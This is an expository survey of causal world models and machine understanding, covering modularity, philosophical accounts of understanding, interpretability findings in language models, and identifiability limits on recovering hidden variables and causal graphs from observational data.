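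Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argued that anyone who thinks of causes as ways to manipulate their effects is committed to the Markov condition. After Cartwright criticised the argument, Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps in it and reconstructed it. Cartwright (2007), in *From metaphysics to method*, was still unpersuaded, objecting that their premise concerns what passing a certain test shows and does not require that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) found the argument invalid as stated and its conclusion substantially weaker than the Markov condition, though reformulating modularity would make the argument valid. A modeller would be safer treating modularity and the Markov condition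 as two assumptions and checking both.

### Mechanistic World Models

A structural causal model attaches each equation to particular variables, which makes it awkward to express that similar things work in similar ways. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of people readily applying what they know about cups to bowls. Posner and colleagues designed their proposal, Mechanistic World Models, for this kind of reuse. It has four components.

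The model has a set of *types*, such as temperature or heat, which describe the role a quantity plays. It learns these types in training without being given labels. It also has *variables*, each with a type, which describe the state of a particular system. These can include fixed parameters as well as changing quantities. A block of flats would have one variable for each flat's temperature and one for each heater's output.

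The third component is a library of *mechanisms*, each of which is a function with a signature that lists the types of its inputs and outputs. For example, the heat balance takes a temperature and an amount of heat, adds them, and returns a temperature. Its signature doesn't specify a particular flat, so the same mechanism applies to every flat in the block. This definition is close to the machine-learning sense of "mechanism", although the paper takes its inspiration from Machamer, Darden and Craver's entities and activities.

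*Bindings* assign a mechanism's roles to actual variables. One binding connects the heat balance to the outdoor temperature and the first flat's heater and temperature, and another connects it to the outdoor temperature and the second flat's heater and temperature. Each variable's type has to match its role, so the model cannot put a temperature where the heat belongs. But if indoor and outdoor temperatures share a type, the type check cannot stop the model from swapping them, and the model has to learn the right assignment from data.

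Training would choose all of this together, by minimising

Ω_p(𝒯, ℳ, Z) + Ω_c({Sₑ}) + Σₑ L_pred(𝒯, Z, ℳ, Sₑ)

Here 𝒯 is the set of types, ℳ the library of mechanisms, Z the variables and Sₑ the bindings for environment e. The last term adds up the prediction errors over all environments. Ω_p penalises complicated types, mechanisms and variables. Ω_c depends on how much the environments reuse the same mechanisms, and it has to fall as reuse rises because the whole sum is minimised. The formula is schematic. It does not specify how to compute either penalty or how much prediction error would justify an extra mechanism, both of which a working system would need.

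The proposal can accommodate the carburettor if the model learns the chamber's shape as a parameter shared by all four laws. It helps less with the philosophers' problem of parts and wholes. Posner and colleagues want simple mechanisms to combine into hierarchies, but their formal definition has no term for levels.

### Systems with some of the parts

Posner and colleagues compared ten existing methods on six features: discovering variables, learning mechanisms, learning structure, compositionality, parsimony, and an architecture that could plausibly scale. None had all six, and the closest, VCD, had four. No method both discovered its variables and learned reusable mechanisms, although the proposal's central claim is that a system has to find the two together.

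COMET learns a library of mechanisms, each a small network. It starts from a scene already divided into objects and trains the networks by competition, so that different networks specialise in different kinds of behaviour. In a new environment, an attention step selects a mechanism for each object, and COMET can adapt by changing these selections and updating only the relevant part of the library. It handles interactions only between pairs of objects and does not yet scale.

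SPARTAN is a world model that learns which objects influence which, but it does not learn a library of separate mechanisms. It uses attention, the operation by which a transformer network selects which inputs to draw on, with a penalty that pushes most of the connections to zero. The remaining connections form a graph of influences between objects, and the graph can change with the situation. For example, two balls might be connected only when they are about to collide. SPARTAN's advantage is scale, since researchers have used the same kind of sparse attention in models of up to seven billion parameters, where it produced simpler internal circuits. Those interpretability experiments show that the technique can run at that size, but not that it recovers the mechanisms of an environment.

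A network can be divided into modules without being modular in the causal sense. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each input to a few specialised subnetworks. Posner and colleagues observe that training shapes these experts to improve prediction, and that they need not correspond to anything in the world that can change separately. For example, an expert that handled all thermostat-controlled houses could always output a temperature of 20.

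### Economy and reuse as evidence

The same example is a problem for the proposed objective. Suppose the training data come from a thousand houses, all with working thermostats set to 20. The rule T = 20 then does as well as T = O + H on prediction and reuse, and better on economy.

The result changes if the houses have different controllers. Suppose one house has the thermostat and another has constant heating of 10. A model with the true heat balance needs three mechanisms: two controllers and one shared balance. A model without it needs four: the two controllers, T = 20 for the first house and T = O + 10 for the second. With n different controllers, the first model needs n + 1 mechanisms and the second needs 2n. A preference for reuse now favours the true equation, because the houses differ in the way an intervention would make them differ. The evidence comes from that variety, and preferring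 reuse is a way to use it.

Equation discovery, a field that searches for short formulas that fit data, gives some support to the preference for economy. One method, SINDy, selects a few terms from a fixed list of candidates, and others penalise long formulas directly. Such methods have recovered the correct laws of several physical systems. But as Posner and colleagues acknowledge, most of these results were rediscoveries of known equations in isolated systems, and the methods had to be given the right variables. Shortness is a better guide to the correct law when someone has already chosen those variables.

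Economy and reuse can therefore help researchers choose which mechanisms to test, but to show that a mechanism is real, they have to change part of the system and check that the rest behaves as the model predicts. Posner and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the true variables and mechanisms are known, so that researchers can check what a model has recovered without relying on its prediction accuracy.

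They also grant that sufficiently capable predictive models may acquire some of these properties through scale alone. A large network trained on enough houses with enough kinds of controller might learn one heat balance and reuse it because that is an efficient way to predict. They argue that building the structure in would be more direct, but nobody has yet shown this, because there is no complete system to compare against a scaled-up predictor.

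## What understanding requires beyond correct prediction

A network that had learned the heat balance T = O + H would correctly predict the indoor temperature with the furnace on or off. Whether it would also understand why the house is warm depends on what understanding is, and philosophers have mostly discussed that question with people in mind.

### Knowing a cause and grasping it

On one account, to understand why something happened is to know its cause. *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, by Grimm, traces this account back at least as far as Aristotle. Peter Lipton, a modern defender, wrote that understanding is not "some sort of superknowledge, but simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Taken at face value, this means a machine could understand why a house is cold by storing a true statement such as "the house is cold because the furnace is off".

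Duncan Pritchard argues that someone can know what caused an event without understanding why it happened. In his example, a fire chief tells a child that faulty wiring burned down the child's house. The chief is reliable and the child believes it, so the child knows the cause. But the child has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard denies that the child understands why the house burned down. Alison Hills gives a similar example from ethics. Someone accepts on authority that eating meat is wrong because farm animals suffer, but can't answer when asked about fish or about animals kept in better conditions.

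Grimm defends the old account by distinguishing two ways of knowing a cause. The child might merely accept what the chief says, or might also grasp how the wiring and the fire are related, and so see that with sound wiring there would have been no fire. Grimm counts only the second as understanding. Pritchard also requires the child to have some conception of *how* bad wiring starts a fire, but Grimm thinks this is only a difference of degree between the child and the chief. Similarly, a cook who knows that chopping onions makes eyes water understands a little, while a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible understands more and can predict what would happen with an onion bred to lack them. Grimm argues that if understanding required the chemistry, there would be no clear reason not to require the underlying physics too, and then hardly anyone would understand anything.

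This brings the old account close to Woodward's, on which we show understanding by answering what-if questions correctly. A machine would have to predict the indoor temperature correctly for combinations of furnace setting and weather that it had not seen. Grimm also extends "cause" to cover other kinds of dependence, since a painting can be beautiful because of its colours without the colours causing its beauty. Finnur Dellsén starts from dependence and holds that to understand a phenomenon is to grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations around it. For the house, that means a model in which T depends on O and H, and H depends on O. The constant model, T = 20, fails because the indoor temperature in it depends on nothing.

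### Skill with theories and reasons

Henk de Regt puts more weight on skill. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning that they can put it to use. One sign that a theory is intelligible to them is that they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A heating engineer, for example, knows without doing any sums that a house will cool when the furnace stops. To meet de Regt's standard, a machine would need this kind of rough foresight as well as precise predictions.

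For Hills, understanding requires "cognitive control" over the relation between a fact and the reasons for it, including the ability to explain it and draw new inferences from it. A controller that predicted every effect of its actions but could not give reasons for them would do well by Woodward's standard but badly by Hills's.

Some philosophers doubt that understanding involves any special ability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports, Emily Sullivan argues that even knowing a traffic light is red requires the ability to get the colour right if it were different. Kareem Khalifa likewise calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". If they are right, Pritchard's child lacks only more knowledge of the ordinary kind. Either way, the child cannot yet answer many questions about wiring and fires, nor could a machine in the same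 position.

### The feeling and the vehicle

Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because bad explanations can satisfy people. De Regt replied that the *feeling* of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often wrongly think they know how a helicopter gains lift or how pedals drive a bicycle. A language model's fluent answer can give its reader the same feeling, but that feeling is not evidence that the reader or the model understands. Nor would a machine's lack of feeling show that it does not understand.

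John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, the representation that carries it. When a driver reads a fuel gauge, the object is the fuel level and the vehicle is the gauge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that AI researchers blur this distinction when they use "feature" both for a part of a network and for the property of the input that it represents. In the house example, the object is the way the temperature depends on weather and heating. The vehicle might be a pattern of activity across thousands of artificial neurons, and a network could represent the outdoor temperature even if no single neuron is dedicated to it.

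### A table of every correct answer

In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that imitates intelligence by looking up its replies in an enormous stored table. A similar table for the house could list the correct indoor temperature for every combination of whole-number outdoor temperature from −20 to 20 and whole-number heat from 0 to 40, in 41 × 41 = 1,681 rows. At O = 5 and H = 0, where the constant model fails, the table correctly gives 5.

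A what-if test therefore cannot catch the table if every test question is already in it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, identifies what is missing as compression. A hypothesis h captures a pattern in the data D only if h, together with whatever details it leaves over, takes less space to write down than the data alone:

L(h) + L(D | h) < L(D)

where L is length in bits. The table saves nothing, because it simply is the data, while "add O and H" replaces all 1,681 rows. Freeborn treats memorisation as the bottom of a scale. Tycho Brahe, who recorded where the planets had been and could predict their positions by interpolation, stands a little above it. Kepler derived the positions from ellipses, Newton derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of distance, and Gauss derived that weakening from a field spreading evenly in three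 dimensions. Each explained something that the previous one had taken as given.

Compression alone would still favour the shorter rule, T = 20. Freeborn therefore also requires the pattern to persist under relevant changes to the system, but deliberately leaves causal mechanisms out of the account. If only changes in the weather are relevant, T = 20 appears to qualify.

The table also copes badly with changes to the house. Suppose an open window lets half of the furnace's warming escape. The heat balance becomes T = O + H/2, which changes only one equation. In the table, 1,640 rows are now wrong (all except the 41 with no heat), and nothing shows that they are wrong for the same reason. A second table could cover open windows, and another could cover each further alteration, but with 100 things that can each be in one of two states, a complete table needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. No network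 could store that many, so a network that reliably answers questions about new combinations must be doing something other than looking them up. Whoever filled in the table also had to work out the answers first, and any understanding would have been in that work.

### A simulator that cannot say what mattered

A hypothetical program computes the motion of every air molecule in the house by correct physics, so it can handle an open window without new rules. One night someone switches off the furnace, unplugs a lamp and moves a chair, and by morning the house is at 5 degrees. The program reproduces the night exactly, but its output is a list of molecular positions, which doesn't identify the switched-off furnace as the cause of the cold.

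A person could find the answer by running the program again with each of the three things undone. Putting the chair back makes almost no difference, and switching the furnace on brings the house to 20. The program gives correct answers to these what-if questions, but the person chose them and compared the results. The person and the program together might meet Woodward's standard. The program alone has all the information needed to work out which factor mattered, but it never does so.

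Adding a routine that makes the comparisons would help. But if it switched off one part at a time, it would miss any part with a working backup, such as one of two heaters. Testing every combination would avoid this mistake, but 20 parts would require 2²⁰ runs, more than a million. To avoid it with fewer runs, the routine would need some information about how the parts are arranged.

### Dominoes, a proof and Bohr's atom

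Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that even accurate world models fall short of human understanding. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They argue that having such a representation does not amount to understanding the world, though they do not deny that AI systems could come to understand it. They base their argument on three cases.

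The first example comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone lines up 641 dominoes as the input and tips the first. This sets off loops of dominoes that test for division by 2, 3, 5 and so on. If a loop finds a divisor, a row called the divisor stretch falls; otherwise a different row falls. With 641, the dominoes in the divisor stretch stay up. A model that tracks dominoes can explain this only by their neighbours staying up too. Gupta and Pruthi hold that the real explanation is that 641 is prime, and that no amount of tracking would reveal it.

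They are right that the chain of neighbours is a poor explanation, for the same reason that a list of molecular positions is a poor explanation of a cold house. But "641 is prime" also leaves out how the machine tests for primes. Suppose someone removes the loop that tests for division by 2. The only prime factor of 512 is 2, so if the loops test only for prime factors, the machine will report that 512 is prime. Someone who knew only that the machine detects primes would predict the opposite. Predicting the mistake requires an intermediate description, in which the parts are loops and each loop tests one divisor.

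Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the reply that a world model could include primality among its states. They answer that if states can contain any abstraction, no failure could count against the framework, and that putting the understanding into the states is circular. This objection is fair when someone adds states afterwards to rescue the theory, but it has less force against a variable that leads to new predictions. For example, a model with a variable for "the loop for 2 has found a divisor" would predict that tipping that loop's last domino by hand will bring down the divisor stretch even when the input is 641, which anyone with the dominoes could test.

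The second case is mathematical proof, a series of steps that follow rules. A world model could track the steps and confirm each one, but Henri Poincaré observed that most people won't say they understand a proof until they also know why its steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi's sharpest example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 is a sum of two squares. For the prime 13, the proof considers all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) with x² + 4yz = 13. There are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A certain rule for pairing up the triples always leaves exactly one without a partner, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs them up, and because their number is odd, at least one triple must again lack a partner. That triple has y equal to z. Here it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

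A reader can check all of this without seeing why anyone would think of those triples. Gupta and Pruthi draw on Jeremy Avigad's list of what people who understand a proof can do, such as pick out the key step, motivate the choices and outline the strategy, and they argue that tracking the steps provides none of these abilities. What-if questions can test part of what is missing, which is knowing what the conclusion depends on. A system would show this knowledge if it could work out which step fails for the prime 7, which is not one more than a multiple of 4 and has no triples. But Gupta and Pruthi seem right that motivating a step takes something else, since it concerns what a mathematician was trying to achieve.

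Their third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. When an electron drops to a lower orbit, the atom emits light at a frequency set by the difference in energy. Bohr adopted this strange restriction to explain why atoms emit light only at sharp, separate frequencies. Karl Popper held that someone who does not know why Bohr adopted it has not understood the theory as a solution to a problem. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that picturing electrons in orbits is not understanding.

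In this case, Popper describes what it takes to understand Bohr's *theory*, which is different from understanding the *atom*. For someone who wants to understand the atom, the theory is only a means, and the important point is that separate orbits give separate frequencies while a continuous range of orbits would not. A model that included the light as well as the electrons could represent that dependence without representing anything about the state of physics in 1913. An AI system meant to predict its surroundings needs to understand physical systems far more often than it needs to understand theories about them.

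### Degrees of understanding in language models

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, set a less demanding standard and find that language models sometimes meet it. They treat understanding as seeing connections and distinguish three tiers of it.

*Conceptual* understanding links the different ways one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had an internal feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

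*State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into facts and, in some cases, keeps those facts up to date. Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, developed an internal record of which discs were on which squares. When researchers altered that record, the network chose moves that were legal on the board described by the altered record.

*Principled* understanding replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them. Another small network learned to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new sums, but after about 10,000 passes through the examples it began to get them right. Researchers found that it treated each number as a rotation around a circle. Turning by 55 steps and then 71 on a circle of 113 steps ends at 13, without a separate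 step to work out the remainder. On one circle the neighbouring answers 12 and 14 score almost as well as 13, so the network used five circles turning at different speeds, and only 13 scored highly on all of them.

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptical objection that resembles the simulator case. An expert could pick out jet streams in the workings of a climate model even if no variable in it stands for them, yet nobody would credit the model with understanding jet streams. The sceptic sees no more reason to credit Othello-GPT with understanding the board. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the network's record of the board is simply organised, seems to mirror the layout of the squares, and has a causal role in choosing moves. The causal role alone does not separate the two cases, since changing the winds in a climate model also changes its forecast. A better contrast is that researchers can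 flip one disc in Othello-GPT's record by itself, whereas moving a jet stream requires changing the winds at many points.

The network that learned remainders has a general rule, so it meets Gupta and Pruthi's requirement for something beyond tracking. It would not meet Hills's requirement, because it could not explain why the rule works. The example has no bearing on physical causes. None of the three tiers requires a model to distinguish what causes an outcome from what accompanies it.

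Beckmann and Queloz also found that good and bad methods operate side by side in the same model, which they call a "motley mix". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) makes this mix central to its account of understanding. On this account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it contains sound internal machinery for the task, that machinery is activated and correctly applied in that case, and it controls the output. The paper separates the *depth* of understanding, or how accurate and general the machinery is, from its *hold*, or how reliably the machinery determines what the model does. One language model had machinery that evaluated arguments correctly by their logical form, but cruder machinery that reacted to implausible premises could override it.

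A model's explanation of a task can also differ from how it performs the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 to get 95 by combining an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the last digit was 5. When asked for its method, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then paired "out" with "soft" when completing a poem. It then correctly said that those words do not rhyme. A correct explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence about how it produces its other answers. The addition example also shows that a rough estimate can be part of a sound method, so finding a shortcut inside a model does not prove that the model lacks understanding.

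### Four conditions

These cases support a working test. A world model understands the mechanism behind a phenomenon to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. It has separable variables. It represents the quantities that the phenomenon depends on, and each can vary in the model while the others stay fixed.
2. It is modular. One causal mechanism in the model can change while the rest stay as they were, except where the real system ties them together.
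3. It represents how the parts are organised to produce the phenomenon, down to a stated level.
4. It uses all of this to produce its own answers to what-if questions that were not in its training data.

The constant model fails all four conditions. The table for the house meets the first because it has separate columns for weather and heat, but the open window shows that it fails the second. It also fails the third and fourth, since it represents no organisation and cannot answer new questions. The molecular simulator does well on the first three if the stated level is molecules, but it falls short on the fourth because it depends on a person to choose and compare its runs. The two equations for the house meet the first two conditions, and they meet the third if the stated level is "controller and house". They meet the fourth only in a system that uses them, so a network that contained both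 equations but answered "20" through a shortcut would fail it.

A model can meet each condition partially. It might separate the weather from the heating but confuse heating with sunshine, or answer nine new questions in ten correctly. Whether it understands also depends on the phenomenon. The two equations are enough to explain how the indoor temperature responds to the furnace, but not how the furnace responds to a broken fan. Similarly, Williams and colleagues argue that no single level of explanation of a neural network is uniquely the mechanism, and that which level matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. Someone who sets the thermostat needs a less detailed explanation than someone who repairs it.

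Few of the philosophers would accept the whole list. Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information, which need not involve variables anyone could change. Cartwright would reject modularity as a general requirement, and the second condition makes an exception for machines like the carburettor. Freeborn's account requires neither the second condition nor the third. Grimm would drop the third for ordinary understanding, since a child who sees that sound wiring would have prevented the fire already understands something. Pritchard would want at least part of the third, and Craver would insist on it. Sullivan and Khalifa could accept the fourth but would see it as a test of ordinary knowledge. The fourth is too weak for Hills, because a system could pass without being able to explain anything, and Gupta and Pruthi would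 add that it leaves out the purposes behind proofs and theories.

The conditions also don't depend on how a system acquired its model. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a history book into a truth, and holds that this reader could still understand the history. Pritchard and Grimm disagree, because such luck is not a way of finding out about the world. A network that learned T = O + H because errors in its training data happened to cancel out would meet all four conditions. That seems right for predicting what the network will do when the furnace fails, but its training would give no reason to expect the same luck in the next house.

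## Why observation alone cannot settle the hidden variables

The first of the four conditions for understanding a mechanism is separable variables. In the heated house these came ready-made, because the log had one column for the outdoor temperature and another for the heat supplied. A robot's camera provides no such columns. The quantities behind its images, such as the position of each object, are hidden variables, and the robot's world model has to find them. Researchers usually write the problem as

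x = f(z)

where z stands for the hidden variables, x for the image and f for the observation function, which turns the one into the other. The training data contain only x. The model has to learn z and f together, and many different pairs can produce the same images.

### When data settle a quantity

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameters always lead to different data:

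P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ ⇒ θ₁ = θ₂

Here θ is whatever the model leaves unspecified, and P_θ is the distribution of observations that the model produces for a given θ. Their example is a coin. If the only parameter is the chance of heads, we can learn it from enough tosses. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" unless the number is negative. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10. No statistical method could distinguish these two cases from the tosses alone, even with a billion of them.

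The tosses still settle the ratio. A definition in Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, allows for such partial success. A target quantity τ is identified at the true model M₀ if every model in the class 𝓜 that produces the same data gives the same τ:

{τ(M) : M ∈ 𝓜, P_M = P_M₀} = {τ(M₀)}

Whether the data determine a hidden variable depends on the model class as well as on the data themselves. If we know that σ is 1, the same tosses also determine μ.

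Exact recovery is often more than anyone needs. Kori and Russo describe a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. One model stores the red block in its first slot and another stores it in its second, and the two make identical predictions. Their definition therefore asks only that models which fit the same kind of data 𝔇 be equivalent:

P_𝔇(W₁) = P_𝔇(W₂) ⇒ W₁ ~ W₂

The symbol ~ means that the two world models differ only in ways that do not matter for the purpose at hand.

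### How much an equivalence leaves open

The strength of a result of this kind depends on its equivalence. Suppose the true hidden variables are four numbers, the temperature and humidity in each of two rooms. The first two formulas below follow *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026). A hat marks what the model has learned.

1. *Relabelling and rescaling*: ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j)), where π reorders the variables and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of one variable. The model might list the kitchen's humidity first and record the bedroom's temperature in Fahrenheit, but each learned coordinate still follows one true variable.
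2. *Blocks*: ẑ_Bₖ = Ψₖ(z_B_π(k)), where each B is a group of variables and each Ψₖ is invertible. The two rooms stay apart, but temperature and humidity within a room may be scrambled together. The model can represent a change to the kitchen as a whole, but has no coordinate for its humidity alone.
3. *Linear mixing*: ẑ = Az + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant shift. Every learned coordinate may now be a weighted sum of all four true variables.
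4. *Arbitrary mixing*: ẑ = h(z), where h is any invertible function. The learned coordinates still contain all the information, but their layout need not reflect the rooms at all.

The order of the middle two is debatable. Linear mixing keeps straight lines straight, while scrambling within a block may not. But scrambling within blocks preserves more of what is needed to answer questions about changing one thing and leaving the rest alone.

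### Two balls and a turned pair of axes

Two balls slide on separate rails under a camera, which takes many unrelated photographs. Let z₁ and z₂ be the balls' distances to the right of the middle. Across the photographs the two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin. A plot of the points is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so a model could just as well learn axes turned by 45 degrees:

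ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The learned coordinates are also independent and standard normal. If the model's observation function rotates them back before drawing the picture, it produces the same photographs with the same frequencies. The first learned coordinate measures how far right the balls are on average, and the second measures how much further right the second ball is than the first.

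Now someone slides the first ball to 2 and leaves the second at 0. Both learned coordinates change, to 1.41 and −1.41. Setting only the first learned coordinate to 1.41 and keeping the second at 0 gives a picture with the balls at 1 and 1. Anyone who mistook the first coordinate for the first ball's position, and changed it to see what happens when only that ball moves, would get a picture in which both balls had moved.

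The turned axes also spoil questions about changes to a mechanism. At first each ball stays where someone puts it. Then an engineer attaches a spring that halves the first ball's displacement every second. In the true variables, one equation changes, from z₁′ = z₁ to z₁′ = z₁/2. In the learned coordinates, both equations change:

ẑ₁′ = ¾ẑ₁ + ¼ẑ₂

ẑ₂′ = ¼ẑ₁ + ¾ẑ₂

A model with these coordinates fails the second condition, modularity, because it fails the first. It can still answer some what-if questions. Given a photograph of the balls in a new position, the model will encode and redraw it correctly, because rotating the axes loses no information.

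Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the rotation problem by comparing the number of knowns and unknowns. A normal distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances. With two hidden variables and a linear observation function, the covariances provide three numbers, but the matrix that mixes the variables has four unknown entries. With ten variables, there are 55 numbers for 100 unknowns. Other distributions provide information beyond their means and covariances, which is enough to fix the axes when the observation function is linear.

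### Impossibility results

A camera image is not a linear function of the hidden variables. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that if the observation function can be any smooth, invertible function, independence between the hidden variables is no longer enough to identify them, whatever their distributions. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the central idea to a construction that the statistician Georges Darmois published in 1952.

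People's heights and weights show how it works. Give each person a percentile for weight among people of the same height:

g(h, w) = P(weight < w | height = h)

A person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, because tall people are as likely as short people to be at the 90th percentile. Height and this percentile together determine weight, so they could pass as the two independent hidden variables behind the data. But the same construction works starting from weight, or from almost any smooth combination of height and weight. Height and weight are correlated, so they cannot both be among the true independent variables, yet the data are consistent with either one. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome absurd.

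A later theorem shows how bad the confusion can get. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, considered any two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density. They proved that there are infinitely many invertible ways to re-encode them such that the new variables have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, while each new variable depends on every old one almost everywhere. The proof constructs such a re-encoding in four steps:

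1. Replace each variable by its percentile, so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The cloud of points is now round.
3. Rotate the cloud so that every new axis mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Take two variables that are already spread evenly between 0 and 1, with values 0.9 and 0.5. Step 2 turns them into 1.28 and 0, a 45-degree rotation gives 0.91 and −0.91, and the last step returns 0.82 and 0.18. The pair (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. Raising only the first true variable from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore moves both of the new ones. An observation function that first undoes the re-encoding will produce the same images, so a method that sees only images has no way to tell which set is real. (Zhang and Chan (2008) had already described the trick of making variables normal and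 rotating them.)

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors, using six methods meant to separate hidden variables without labels. The random seed and the tuning seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without consulting the true factors. The experiment used methods and small networks from 2018, so it is weak evidence about current systems. The theorem still holds, but it covers only learners that receive unrelated observations and nothing else. Most world models train on richer data, in the form of video, often with a record of actions.

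The theorem also leaves out any structure that real scenes may have. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts this and adds that some models may naturally settle on the true variables. For example, a preference for simple observation functions might rule out the re-encoding of the evenly spread variables, because it bends space in a complicated way. But if the true observation function for the two balls were linear, the preference would not help, because the turned version would be linear too. An inductive bias helps only if it matches the world that produced the data, and the images alone cannot show that it does.

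### Tied causal graphs

Recording the right variables does not end the problem. Ni gives an example that we can picture as three gauges on an unfamiliar machine, with readings X, Y and W measured from their averages:

X = noise, Y = 2X + noise, W = 3Y + noise

The three noise terms are independent and normally distributed. Turning X up by 1 raises W by 6 on average. But the same records fit three different causal graphs:

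X → Y → W

X ← Y → W

X ← Y ← W

With suitable coefficients, all the graphs produce the same distribution of readings. In the second and third graphs, turning X by hand does not change W, so the effect of X on W is either 6 or 0, and we cannot tell which from the records.

Such graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences. Here all three imply that X carries no further information about W once Y is known. Two graphs without loops are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and agree on where arrows from two unconnected variables meet. The graph X → Y ← W is not equivalent to these three, because it implies that X and W are independent unless Y is known.

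Recovering even the set of tied graphs requires an assumption, called faithfulness, that no effects cancel exactly. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, cite a well-known result that, for any fixed graph, exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the effects are set more or less at random. But engineers don't choose their designs at random. They build a thermostat so that the furnace cancels the weather's effect on indoor temperature, and a method that relied on faithfulness would therefore leave the heated house's indoor temperature unconnected to either the weather or the furnace.

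### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, the result that data from one of Pearl's three levels almost never determine the answers at a higher one, is a general version of this problem. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a formal statement. Let L₁(M), L₂(M) and L₃(M) be everything that a structural causal model M implies at each level. For a true model M*, a higher level j *collapses* to a lower level i if

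Lᵢ(M) = Lᵢ(M*) ⇒ Lⱼ(M) = Lⱼ(M*) for every model M

By the theorem, matching the true model at the lower level guarantees a match at the higher level only for a set of true models that has measure zero among all structural causal models. Picking one of these models at random would be like drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and getting exactly one half.

The theorem also covers the step from experiments to counterfactuals. Ibeling and Icard give a small example with two random binary variables, which works like a staircase lamp with two switches. In one house, the lamp is on when the switches match, and someone out of sight sets the second switch at random each time. In another house, the visible switch is disconnected and the lamp follows the hidden one. In both houses, the lamp is on half the time for either position of the visible switch, whether an experimenter sets that switch or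 only observes it. But if the lamp is on and the visible switch had been in the other position, the lamp would have been off in the first house and still on in the second.

Since "measure zero" depends on a choice of measure, Ibeling and Icard proved a topological version that does not need one. It implies that no amount of statistical data could verify an assumption that would generally let a researcher infer counterfactuals from experiments. Knowing the variables' order in time does not remove the difficulty.

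Neither version rules out causal inference from records combined with outside knowledge, as in the drug example.

### Identifiable for which purpose

Because a world model has several parts, Kori and Russo argue that asking whether it is identifiable as a whole is the wrong question. They propose stating, for each component, what the data may leave open. The main entries in their scheme are roughly these:

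| Component | Differences that may remain |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | Linear mixing and a shift; only relabelling, rescaling and a shift under stronger assumptions |
| Objects | Which slot holds which object |
| Causal graph | Any Markov equivalent graph |
| Effects of actions | Only a relabelling that applies to states and actions alike |
| Utility (how good an outcome is) | None, once states are matched |

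A translation between two models must also relabel states and actions consistently. Suppose one model keeps the red block in slot 1 and the blue block in slot 2, and another does the reverse. They are equivalent only if "push the red block" acts on slot 1 in the first model and on slot 2 in the second. If only the states were relabelled, the second model would predict that the blue block moves. When a single translation T works for states, actions and utilities throughout, the best plan in one model corresponds to the best plan in the other, and both have the same expected utility.

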